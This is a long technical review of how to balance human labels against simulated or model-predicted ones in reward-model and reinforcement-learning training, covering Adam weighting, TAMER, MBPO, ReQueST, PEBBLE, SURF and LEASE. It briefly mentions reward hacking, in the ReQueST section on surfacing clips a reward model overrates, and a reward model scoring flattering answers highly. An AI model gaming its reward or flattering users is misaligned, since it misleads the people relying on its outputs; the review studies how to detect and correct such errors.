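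At a learning rate of 0.76, each human label replaces most of the previous estimate. If $V$ is 0.5 and a person gives a score of 1, $V$ jumps to 0.88. On average, 19 simulated updates follow before the next human label, and together they close only about 17% of the gap between the new estimate and the simulated rewards. The estimate is right on average, but at any moment it mostly reflects the last person's score.

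Oversampling gives the same 80% with much less wobble. Part of the difference comes from slower learning, but even at a common rate of 0.0475, which matches the average speed of the third row, the wobble is only 0.16. However, each human label now comes up 76 times as often as each simulated reward. If the situation has only four human labels, their average is typically off by 0.5, and repeating them produces a very steady estimate of that wrong average. A large neural network can also memorise individual labels, including careless ones.

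A team that can't oversample can lower both learning rates together. Only their ratio affects the resting point, so $h$ = 0.0076 and $s$ = 0.0001 still give human judgement 80% of the weight. The wobble falls to about 0.06, but learning takes 100 times as many updates. Starting with high rates and reducing both during training saves some of that time.

### How Adam changes the weights

Large models usually train with Adam or a similar optimiser instead of plain SGD. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

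$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

This formula leaves out a correction for the first few steps. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly the averages change, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by 100, so the step stays almost the same. So if a team trains on human labels alone, raising their loss weight does almost nothing.

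With two sources, the weight's effect under Adam depends on how the batches mix them. Suppose one batch in 20 contains only human labels, the rest contain only model labels, and the human loss has a weight of 19. For a parameter that only the human batches affect, the weight cancels. For a parameter that both affect equally, Adam's divisor $\sqrt{v}$ settles at about 4.4 times its unweighted value. The human pull then grows 4.4 times instead of 19, and the pull of the model labels shrinks 4.4 times. The weight still increases the human pull 19 times relative to the model pull, but training on the model labels slows. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) also derives that, under Adam, task weights cancel for parameters that belong to a single task but still matter for shared ones.

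Long blocks from one source distort the weights more. With the usual settings, $m$ reflects roughly the last 10 batches and $v$ the last 1,000. If a run of human batches with a weight of 19 follows a long run of model-labelled ones, $m$ rises much faster than $v$. Assuming equal and steady gradients, the steps grow to about six times their normal size within 15 batches, then shrink back as $v$ catches up, until the weight has no effect after a few thousand batches.

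Jean, Firat and Johnson (2019) explain in *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* that scaling each source's gradients does not weight the sources if each has its own Adam optimiser, because each optimiser cancels its own scale. They say that sharing one optimiser and changing the learning rate from source to source also causes problems, because Adam's running average of gradients, $m$, carries gradients from one source into the next source's step. They used separate optimisers with different learning rates, and suggested a shared optimiser with scaled gradients as an alternative.

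The simplest choice for the chatbot team is to put both kinds of label in every batch, apply the loss weights within the batch and use one optimiser. Both kinds of label share nearly all of the reward model's parameters, so Adam's rescaling mostly preserves the relative loss weights. The team can check this by measuring how far each source moves the parameters after the rescaling, which can't be worked out from the loss weight alone.

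Jean and colleagues also compared learning rates with sampling shares, using 1 million English–German sentence pairs and almost 40 million English–French ones. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. Models trained on one language alone scored 24.90 for German and 40.80 for French. Drawing 25% of the examples from German and 75% from French gave 26.16 and 41.00. Learning rates that adjusted to each language's progress gave 25.58 and 40.89. The difference is small, and the methods also differed in that the sampling schedule was fixed while the learning rates were adaptive, but these results are no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

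Units also affect the weights. If people give scores and the AI model makes comparisons, the two losses have different scales before anyone chooses a weight. Changing the human scores from a 0–5 scale to a 0–100 scale makes their squared error 400 times larger. Some methods set weights automatically from the size of each loss. *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch* (2026) proves that its weights stay the same when every loss grows by the same factor, but this proof doesn't cover a change to the human scale alone.

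### Human data last, or mixed throughout

Order can change the balance even if every example has the same loss weight and learning rate. If a value has finished training on simulated rewards and then receives $n$ human updates at rate $h$, the simulated rewards keep a share of

$$(1-h)^n$$

When training on human data comes last, at a learning rate of 0.01, human judgement accounts for 80% of the weight after 160 updates and 99% after 500. If simulated data comes last instead, its rewards displace the human ones just as quickly. A team that trains on human data last therefore sets the weight by choosing when to stop, whereas mixing the two throughout keeps the weight independent of the stopping time.

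Neural networks forget earlier training unevenly, so a final round of training on human labels about medical questions may do little to correct a bias the model learned on relationship questions. A separate final round removes the need to balance human and simulated data within a batch, but the model sees only the small human set during that round and can memorise it. Under Adam, the learning rate and the number of updates control the size of the effect, and a loss weight hardly matters.

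Li and colleagues tested several training orders on translation data. Order Matters, an existing method, trains first on the languages with plenty of data and adds the scarce ones at the end. Unimax, another existing method, oversamples the scarce languages early and drops them after a set number of repetitions. The researchers' own method, Cooldown, oversamples them heavily for the first half of training, then samples each language in proportion to its data. By its formula, a source with 1% of the data would get about 28% of the samples in the first half.

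Cooldown did better than both. Compared with proportional sampling throughout, it improved the scarcest languages by 3.1 BLEU points and cost the common ones 0.2. Compared with heavy oversampling throughout, it did about as well on the scarce languages and 1.5 points better on the common ones. (A later heading in the paper states that increasing the oversampling works better than decreasing it, which conflicts with the main results.)

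This is evidence that early oversampling limits memorisation, but it doesn't settle the order for human and model labels. Model labels can be biased versions of human ones, a problem that doesn't arise between Czech and Romanian sentences. Ending training mostly on biased model labels would reintroduce the bias. If the model labels are cheap but unreliable, it makes more sense to use them heavily at the start and raise the human share later, while keeping some of both in every batch and watching the loss on held-out human labels for signs of memorisation.

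### Learning from a live trainer

Many of these choices arose in earlier systems that learned from a person watching them act. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The trainer pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent used these human labels to learn a reward model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, that predicted the trainer's response to action $a$ in situation $s$, and it took the action with the highest prediction. It ignored the programmed reward, so human labels had all the weight.

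Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines, while a reinforcement learning method from earlier work cleared 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. A genetic algorithm eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game, but it learned nothing in its first 500 games. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, 19 people trained agents that beat a well-tuned reinforcement learner for the first five attempts and were about equal to it afterwards. The trainers were told to maximise the programmed reward, so these results show how quickly people can teach a task with a known score. They don't measure how well an agent learns human values.

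TAMER worked with simple descriptions of each situation. Deep TAMER, from Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, used a neural network to learn the Atari game Bowling from images of the screen. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, far too fast for a person to judge each step. The researchers therefore spread each key press over recent steps, using a loss weight equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to that step:

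$$w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} f_{\text{delay}}(t)\,dt$$

The step lasted from $t_s$ to $t_e$, the key press came at $t_f$, and $f_{\text{delay}}$ is the assumed distribution of human response times. The main version treated all delays between a fraction of a second and four seconds as equally likely, so each step in that window got a weight of about 0.013. When the researchers tried a distribution concentrated on short delays, the agents did worse. People often waited to see how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, so the shorter delays put the weight on the wrong actions.

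Deep TAMER also used repeated updates. It trained on each key press when it arrived, stored it in a feedback replay buffer, and trained on a sample from the buffer every 10 steps. Trainers pressed a key about once every 25 steps, so 100 steps produced about 4 new labels and 14 updates. Memorisation was less of a danger than in a full-sized network, because the human labels trained only a small network with 16 units in each hidden layer. This network sat on top of image-processing layers that the researchers had already trained on unlabelled screens and frozen.

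Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed the trainers' own scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Another nine people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents failed to learn a useful policy. Two standard reinforcement learning methods also failed to learn one in the same 15 minutes.

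### Adding human feedback to a programmed reward

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways to combine a finished human reward model with a programmed reward, an approach they called TAMER+RL. They tested each on Mountain Car for 500 attempts, over at least 30 runs, using two reward models, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of the 19 trainers.

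The most successful version added the human prediction to the value function $Q$ only when the agent chose an action:

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(s,a) + \beta\,\hat{H}(s,a)\,\big]$$

The weight $\beta$ shrank by 2% after each attempt, so it halved about every 34 attempts and fell to 13% of its starting value after 100. The value function still learned from the programmed reward. With the typical trainer's reward model, this version beat both the human reward model alone and reinforcement learning alone. Three of the four best versions overall used a fading weight, and none of the four worst did.

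Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, tested the four best versions on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and tried a wide range of values for $\beta$. Human feedback helped most when it influenced only the choice of action. Adding it to the reward was less effective, and in the pole task it made no significant difference even at the best value of $\beta$.

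They also let people train the agent while it learned from the programmed reward. Because a trainer might step in at any time, human influence rose in the kinds of situation where the trainer had recently given feedback and faded wherever the feedback stopped, rather than following a single fading schedule. The agents did better than reinforcement learning alone on both tasks, but one of the researchers did all the training, and three runs per condition were too few to establish statistical significance.

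Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined Deep TAMER with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns a value function. The two networks trained separately, one on human feedback and the other on the programmed reward, and the agent took the action with the highest weighted sum:

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\,\alpha_q\,\hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h\,\hat{H}(s,a)\,\big]$$

Both weights started at 1, and $\alpha_h$ shrank by 0.01% at every step, halving about every 6,900 steps. The two networks used different scales, so equal weights didn't give them equal influence. The human feedback was always 1 or −1, while in one task, a taxi game, a correct drop-off earned 20 points. Unlike the four training methods, combining the networks at this stage lets a team change the balance without retraining anything.

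The main experiments, in a small maze and the taxi game, simulated human feedback with a program that gave positive feedback for moves that brought the agent closer to its goal and negative feedback for the others. The researchers delayed the feedback, dropped some of it at random and, in some tests, stopped it after 30 attempts. DQN-TAMER did best when the feedback stopped, while Deep TAMER stalled. Adding the feedback directly to the programmed reward helped when the feedback arrived immediately, but helped little when it was late. In a demonstration with a real person, a small robot car learned a maze from facial expressions, even though its classifier confused approval with disapproval about 15% of the time.

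These fading schedules suit tasks where the programmed reward is correct by definition. Human feedback gets the agent started, and fading it out removes the trainer's mistakes. The chatbot team wants its system to learn human judgement, so copying the schedule would gradually remove what the system is meant to learn. If the team fades anything, it should be the influence of the model labels.

Later work moved away from live key presses. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes systems in which people block dangerous actions, and others in which they compare short clips, the method that led to today's chatbot training. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to read approval or disapproval from brain signals. Zhang and colleagues also describe COACH, a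 2017 method that treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action is better or worse than the agent's current behaviour. For example, a trainer may praise a clumsy first success but ignore the same action a week later. If people do judge this way, a label stored in a replay buffer can become wrong as the agent improves, and each extra update on it gives the outdated judgement more weight.

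## Choosing the share of simulated experience when learning a value function

When stored experience goes out of date, a learned simulator can predict what would happen if the current policy acted in the same situations. The usual way to combine stored and simulated experience is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. Most of the evidence about Dyna comes from experiments on virtual robots with programmed rewards. These experiments show how far to trust predictions of what happens next, but they don't test predictions of what people want.

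Below, a real step is one taken in the physics engine that stands in for the real world, and a simulated step is one predicted by a learned simulator, called a *world model*.

### The Dyna loop and two ways to run it

A Dyna system repeats five operations:

1. The policy takes one real step.
2. The system stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation.
3. From time to time, it retrains the world model on everything stored so far. The model learns to predict the reward and the next situation from a situation and an action.
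4. It picks stored situations, lets the current policy choose actions in them, and uses the world model to predict the results.
5. It updates the value function and the policy on batches of real and simulated steps.

Two settings control the balance between real and simulated experience. The *real share*, $\beta$, is the fraction of each batch drawn from real steps. *Updates per real step*, $G$, is the number of batches the system trains on before it acts again. For every real step, the system therefore trains on $\beta G$ batches' worth of real data and $(1-\beta)G$ batches' worth of simulated data.

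The best-known modern version is model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns from real data alone. Lai, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that MBPO uses 5% real data and makes 20 updates per real step. *MAD-TD*, by Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), instead fills 95% of each batch with real steps and makes eight updates per real step.

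| Method | Real share | Updates per real step | Real batches per real step | Simulated batches per real step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MBPO | 5% | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| MAD-TD | 95% | 8 | 7.6 | 0.4 |

MBPO's 5% share of real data looks less extreme in the table, because MBPO trains on its real data as often as SAC does and adds 19 batches' worth of simulated data for each real batch. MAD-TD gets most of its extra training from reusing real data, and uses a small share of simulated data to keep that reuse stable.

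Both recipes worked on the tasks their designers chose. On the four-legged Ant task, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. When Janner and colleagues gave SAC as many updates as MBPO but no simulated data, it learned only slightly faster than usual, so most of MBPO's advantage came from the simulated data.

They also tested how far ahead to simulate. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, predicting a single step from each stored situation kept much of the benefit. Sequences of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but gave worse results, and sequences of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

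Their theory helps to explain when simulation is worthwhile. They derived a limit on how much worse a policy could do in reality than in a mixture of real and simulated steps. Leaving out a constant, the limit simplifies to

$$\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}$$

where $k$ is the number of simulated steps in a row and $\gamma$ is the discount on later reward. $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ measures the world model's error when the current policy acts. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the limit whenever

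$$\epsilon_m < \gamma^k \epsilon_\pi$$

The first simulated step is therefore worth taking if the world model's error is smaller than the change in policy since the stored data was collected. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the model error is 90% as large as the change in policy, the rule allows about ten simulated steps.

An earlier version of the limit was based on a more pessimistic assumption about how inaccurate the world model would become when the policy changed, and under that assumption the best amount of simulation was none. Janner and colleagues then measured the model's error and found that it grew as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data. The case for simulated experience depends on this measurement, so a team would need to repeat it for its own simulator.

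### Why a little simulated data steadies a value function

Stored data can be plentiful and still lack the actions that matter most. For each real step, the value function $Q$ learns from the target

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $a'$ is the action that the *current* policy would take there. The stored data contains the action an older policy took in $s'$, which may differ from $a'$.

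Suppose a robot reaches a ledge. The old policy always stepped back from it, but the current one would jump. Jumping is worth 2, but the value function was not trained on any jumps and estimates 10. Each update to the value of the step before the ledge uses that 10, so the error spreads to earlier situations. Training the policy makes this worse, because the policy learns to choose the actions with the highest estimated value and so favors overestimated ones.

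Acting in the real world eventually corrects the mistake, because the robot jumps and falls. But with many updates per real step, the error can spread far before that happens. A simulated step can correct it sooner. If the world model predicts a bad fall and the resulting target is 3, training pulls the estimate from 10 towards 3. The true value is 2, so the prediction is imperfect, but reaching the target would still cut the error from 8 to 1.

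*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes the same effect in MBPO, where simulated steps follow the current policy and so move the training data closer to what that policy does.

Voelcker and colleagues measured the problem on the task of teaching a virtual dog to walk. They set aside about 5% of the real steps, reset the physics engine to those situations and let the current policy act. The value function was less accurate for these new actions than for those in the set-aside data, and its overestimates grew with the number of updates per real step. Adding 5% simulated data closed the gap in accuracy and removed the early overestimates.

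Adding simulated data also improved the results. On the dog tasks, performance improved or held steady with extra updates when simulated data was included, but stayed flat or got worse without it.

Two further tests support the explanation. The benefit disappeared when the simulated steps used random actions instead of the current policy's, so the extra data helped only when it covered the actions that policy would take. Performance also fell steadily as the world model was made smaller, and with the smallest models it was worse than with no simulated data.

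A chatbot's data has a similar gap, because its logs contain answers from older versions, while a value function has to estimate the value of partial answers that only the current version would write. A simulated user could supply the missing reactions, but a reward model would still have to score them, and none of these robot experiments tested a learned model of human judgement.

### Raising the real share as real data accumulates

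The best share can change during training. Lai and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error of a value function trained on a mixture of real and simulated experience. Two of its terms depend on the share of real experience. These are sampling error, which comes from training on too few steps in total, and model error, which grows as simulated steps are added.

With 1,000 real steps, a real share of 5% gives 20,000 real and simulated steps in total, while a share of 50% gives 2,000. The lower share reduces sampling error but exposes the value function to more of the world model's mistakes. The best balance between these errors depends on the real share divided by the number of real steps. If 5% is right with 1,000 real steps, then about 50% is right with 10,000, because the total is again 20,000.

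The limit contains unknown constants, so it shows which way the share should change but not what the share should be. It also assumes that the world model's accuracy is fixed. In practice, the model improves as real data arrives, which is a reason to trust it more.

The averaging formula for labels is consistent with Lai and colleagues' finding. With 10,000 model labels and a bias of 0.2, increasing the number of human labels from 100 to 1,000 raises the best human share from 80% to about 98%.

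AutoMBPO is a controller built to find good schedules in practice by adjusting MBPO during training. At regular intervals, it can raise or lower the share of real experience, change the number of updates per real step and retrain the world model. On some tasks it can also change the length of the simulated sequences. The controller learns by reinforcement learning, with the robot's performance as its reward.

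AutoMBPO beat the original MBPO on all six robot tasks. Its controller raised the share of real experience on every task as training went on. Adjusting only this share kept much of the improvement on almost all tasks, while adjusting any other single setting helped on only some.

The learning curves in these comparisons don't count the large number of real steps the controller used beforehand, when it practised on the same task by running MBPO from scratch many times. A team that can't do many full training runs could copy the general pattern of starting with a low real share and raising it, but it couldn't expect to match the reported gains.

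### When simulated experience makes learning worse

MBPO's early successes came from a narrow set of tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, compared MBPO with SAC on two collections of robot tasks that use the same physics engine. On six tasks from OpenAI Gym, MBPO learned faster and reached higher scores. On 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with the same settings, it sometimes matched SAC but often learned more slowly. On six of these 15 tasks, it never did better than a random policy. A second Dyna method, built on a different base algorithm, failed in the same way.

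The researchers then varied the share of simulated data on two of the failed tasks, making a one-legged robot stand and making a humanoid stand. Final scores fell as the simulated share rose, and on the humanoid task even a small amount of simulated data lowered them greatly. The researchers also tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 training runs, including larger world models and more frequent retraining, but no combination produced consistent learning.

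MAD-TD, with its 5% simulated share, worked well on humanoid and dog tasks from the same collection. It differs from MBPO in many other ways, including how its world model represents situations and what the model learns to predict, so the share alone can't explain why MAD-TD succeeded and MBPO failed. MBPO's failure therefore doesn't show that simulated experience deserves almost no weight on these tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also point out that DreamerV3, another method that learns from simulated experience, performs very well on the DeepMind tasks.

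An inaccurate world model seemed the likely cause, so the researchers generated the simulated steps with the physics engine itself, which made every prediction correct. MBPO then learned on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC.

Something other than prediction error was therefore limiting MBPO's performance, partly because its networks lost some of their ability to learn over many updates. Restarting the policy and value networks at intervals let MBPO overtake ordinary SAC on two tasks with a four-legged robot. But restarts also helped SAC, which then beat MBPO on most tasks.

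### A simulator fault that looked like a weighting fault

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, found a more specific cause. They took stored data from a successful SAC run on the humanoid standing task and fed it gradually to MBPO's world model. This showed how the model learned from good data, rather than from data collected by a failing policy. The world model predicted rewards close to zero, although the real rewards were well above zero.

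The mistake arose because one network was trained to predict both the change in the robot's situation and the reward, with a single loss covering all these quantities. Their numerical scales were very different, so the network learned the reward badly. The same problem with units arises when human scores and AI comparisons share a loss, but here it occurred inside the simulator.

Simulated steps made up 95% of each batch, so the false rewards swamped the accurate ones. Suppose the real reward averages 0.8 and the world model always predicts 0. If both kinds of step cover the same situations, the value function learns from these average rewards:

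| Real share | Average reward with the fault | Average reward after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.80 |

With a discount of 0.99, an average reward of 0.04 gives a long-run value of 4, but the true value is 80. A team that varied only the share of real data would see results improve each time it raised that share. It might then settle on 95% real data and never discover a repairable fault in the simulator.

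The world model's overall error might not reveal the fault either. In their first paper, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the combined error in predicting the next situation and the reward. If the numbers describing the situation have a combined size of 20, predicting a reward of 0 instead of 0.8 adds an error of only 4%. Checking predicted rewards separately on held-out real steps would reveal the problem immediately.

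A second fault was that MBPO's world model predicted the change from one situation to the next. This common choice works well for smooth movements, but on the humanoid task it made the model's predictions very uncertain. Predicting the next situation itself, instead of the change, reduced the uncertainty.

The fix was to put every predicted quantity on a comparable scale and to predict the next situation directly. Neither change was enough alone. With both changes and the simulated share still at 95%, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil now counted as MBPO failures (the first paper had counted six). It also kept its good results on the Gym tasks.

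The remaining two tasks involved the one-legged robot, whose contact sensor readings change abruptly in ways the world model handles poorly. Removing that sensor let the repaired method match SAC on standing but not on hopping.

A repaired but imperfect world model beat SAC on most of the tasks it was tested on, which is odd because a perfect one had not. The two tests used different sets of tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Either way, the five successes show that a simulated share of 95% was not bad in itself.

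Some methods try to avoid such trouble by discarding simulated steps when the world model is uncertain. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two of these on the humanoid standing task, including the one from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*. Both failed until the researchers repaired the world model. Discarding uncertain steps therefore doesn't replace comparing the simulator's predictions with real outcomes.

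That comparison is easy when a program supplies the true reward. A team training an AI on human values has only a reward model to score simulated behaviour, and the reward model's training data may not have included anything similar. If the reward model scored every simulated conversation too low, the results would again improve as the simulated share fell. To find the cause, the team would have to ask people to judge some of the simulated conversations.

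### Asking people to judge simulated behaviour

Another advantage of having people judge simulated behaviour is that the system can choose what to show them. Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), uses a world model to create four kinds of clip. Two kinds show behaviour on which several reward models disagree and behaviour unlike anything already labelled. The other two show behaviour that the reward model scores very high, which can expose reward hacking, and behaviour it scores very low, which can reveal dangers.

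For each kind, ReQueST searches for the clip $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful the clip would be and $p$ is the probability that the world model gives it. The setting $\lambda$ decides how much realism counts. At zero, the search can produce clips that could never happen. At a very high value, it can show only what the world model considers possible, and so may miss rare situations.

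The best value depended on the task. In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and was tested in the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST succeeded only when it could place the agent anywhere on the map, including places the agent couldn't reach from its starting corner. In a car-racing game, where training and test conditions were alike, strictly realistic clips worked best. The researchers had designed the navigation task so that unrealistic clips would help, and their programmed labellers, unlike people, could label an impossible scene as easily as a real one.

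Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas with real labellers in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They used a similar car-racing game and trained a world model on 600 recorded episodes of human driving, including some deliberate mistakes.

The researchers had a person drive inside the world model to produce clips, instead of running a search for useful ones. Ten episodes of about 30 seconds each were enough. The system cut these episodes into short clips, which the person compared in pairs. The reward model trained on these comparisons then guided a planner that drove the car in the actual game. The researchers used the game's programmed reward only to grade the result.

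The person also gave a reason for each choice. They first said whether each clip was safe, meaning the car stayed off the grass and the kerb. If only one was safe, the system recorded a target probability of 1 for that clip. If both were safe, the person said which they preferred, and the system recorded a target of 0.75 for the preferred clip.

Giving safety judgements a target of 1 and ordinary preferences a target of 0.75 works like a loss weight, because a comparison's effect on the reward model depends on how far the prediction is from the target. When the model scores both options equally and so predicts 0.5, a safety judgement has an effect of 0.5 and an ordinary preference has an effect of 0.25. The ordinary preference stops widening the gap between the options once the prediction reaches 0.75, which corresponds to a difference of 1.1 in total score, while the safety judgement keeps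 widening it however large it becomes. The team can therefore choose how much weight to give human labels according to the reason behind them.

The researchers compared four versions, all using the same world model:

| Who made the clips | What the person gave | Answering time for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST's search | A label for each moment | 102 minutes |
| A person driving | A label for each moment | 61 minutes |
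| A person driving | Comparisons | 62 minutes |
| A person driving | Comparisons with safety reasons | 66 minutes |

With ReQueST, the labeller also had to wait about four hours while it searched for clips, whereas the other versions took five minutes of driving. Its final driving scores were lower than those from human-made clips with the same kind of label, but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.06). Comparisons gave better scores than moment-by-moment labels when labellers spent the same amount of time answering.

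Adding safety reasons almost eliminated driving on the grass. It also made the car slow down for corners, so it scored lower than with plain comparisons that allowed ties. The labels had moved the policy towards what the labeller marked as most important, at the expense of speed.

Kazantzidis and colleagues then tested the effect of bad labels. Corrupting 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips did limited harm to the version with safety reasons, since those answers had less weight. Errors in the safety judgements did much more harm, because the extra weight that makes correct judgements more useful also makes wrong ones more damaging. The method tolerated errors in up to 10% of these judgements but broke down beyond 15%.

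A second person repeated all 600 comparisons. Among the pairs that neither person skipped, the two disagreed on about 2% of the comparisons involving unsafe driving and 23% of the others. Training on the second person's labels gave a similar driving score and no driving on the grass. The agreement is encouraging, but it is easy to judge whether a car is on the grass.

Both people skipped 172 of the 600 comparisons, or 29%. Some pairs were ambiguous, and others contained visual glitches from the world model. A harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, produced more glitches and required more comparisons. A team planning how many human labels to buy should allow for simulated clips that people can't judge.

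Skipping glitches removes only the errors people can see. A clip may look normal and still show the car taking a corner at a speed that would send the real car off the road. A person can correctly label what the clip shows, but a planner that relies on the same prediction will drive too fast. In the simpler game, cutting the recorded episodes from 600 to 25 only moderately reduced performance, even though the world model could barely reproduce corners. With 10 episodes, the car managed only trivial driving, although the person had answered just as many questions.

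## Reusing old human labels and adding labels predicted by a model

A person can judge only a tiny part of what a system does during training, so a reward model trained on that person's earlier labels scores the rest. The reward model can also learn from new labels that it predicts itself. Both practices save human time, but they let the reward model's mistakes spread to behaviour that no person has seen.

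### Why stored rewards go stale

A replay buffer stores each step with its reward. A programmed reward stays correct while stored, but a reward model only predicts the reward, and its predictions change whenever it learns from new human labels.

Suppose an early reward model scores flattering answers at 0.8, and training on new human labels lowers that score to 0.2. If 90% of the flattering answers in the buffer still carry the old score, the value function learns an average reward of 0.74. The old score still has an effective weight of 90%, although people have already corrected it.

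Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by training only on fresh behaviour, which takes far more experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the buffer and, each time the reward model changed, used the new version to recompute every stored reward. This takes computing time but no human time, and the human labels stay the same.

The researchers tested relabelling on a four-legged walking robot, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per condition. Relabelling improved learning significantly, and letting the robot explore before the first comparison improved it further. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons did as well as SAC with the true reward. A program made these comparisons from the true reward, so none contained human error.

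In smaller trials, Lee and colleagues acted as the trainers themselves. One virtual robot had learned to get the maximum programmed reward by walking on one leg, and it learned to walk on two from 200 human comparisons.

Relabelling also spreads the newest reward model's errors to every stored step at once. It can't update outdated human labels, which remain a problem for any method that stores and reuses them, as Deep TAMER does.

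### Letting the reward model predict labels

The buffer also contains countless pairs of clips that no one has compared. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added some of these to PEBBLE's training data. The reward model predicts which clip in a pair is better, and the system treats the prediction as a label if its probability is above a threshold $\tau$. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predicted}}$$

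The threshold was 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, and the loss weight $\lambda$ was 1. After each round of human feedback, the system drew ten unlabelled pairs for every labelled one. Each loss is an average over its own pairs, so the extra unlabelled pairs don't increase the weight of the predicted labels.

The predicted labels affect training less than their weight of $\lambda = 1$ implies. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a label that the model already gives a probability of 99% produces a gradient of size 0.01 on the difference in predicted reward, while a human label that it gives 50% produces one of 0.5. SURF also trains on randomly shortened versions of the clips. The model may be less sure about these, and the label predicted from the full clips then produces a larger gradient.

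On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF matched SAC with 400 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. SURF matched SAC on four of six robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. On a walking task, the predicted labels helped even without the shortened clips. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 made results worse. Adjusting $\lambda$ improved results more than adjusting the threshold or the number of unlabelled pairs per batch. A program that was always right again supplied the labels in place of humans.

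Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, also used a world model to generate the clips, so both the behaviour and the labels were synthetic. They trained three reward models on the same human labels and accepted a predicted label only if the models' average confidence exceeded 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task, and the standard deviation of their three predictions was below 0.05 or 0.08.

The researchers compared results from 100 labels, with and without LEASE, to earlier results from 2,000 labels. In the walking and running tasks, the labels came from people recruited online, and in the robot-hand tasks, they came from the programmed reward. CQL and IQL are standard methods for training a policy from stored data alone. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and a score of 100 matches an expert one.

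| Tasks and training method | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Walking and running, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

With CQL, LEASE recovered nearly all of the loss on the walking and running tasks, but with IQL it recovered only about a tenth. The worst case was a one-legged robot trained with IQL on a mixture of medium and expert behaviour. Its score was 94.3 with 2,000 labels, 56.0 with 100 and 55.9 with LEASE, so the predicted labels did not help in the case where having fewer human labels lowered the score most. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of behaviour in the data.

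Cutting the human labels from 100 to 20 lowered LEASE's average score on the walking and running tasks by less than a point under CQL. The researchers attribute this to the tasks' rewards being simple enough to learn from very few labels, but human values are unlikely to be that simple.

### Why confident labels can still be wrong

On three robot-hand tasks, 87.4% of predicted labels were correct with both of LEASE's tests, compared with 86.0% with the confidence test alone and 85.4% with no test. Even with both tests, about one label in eight was wrong. The gains reported in the paper's text are larger than its table supports.

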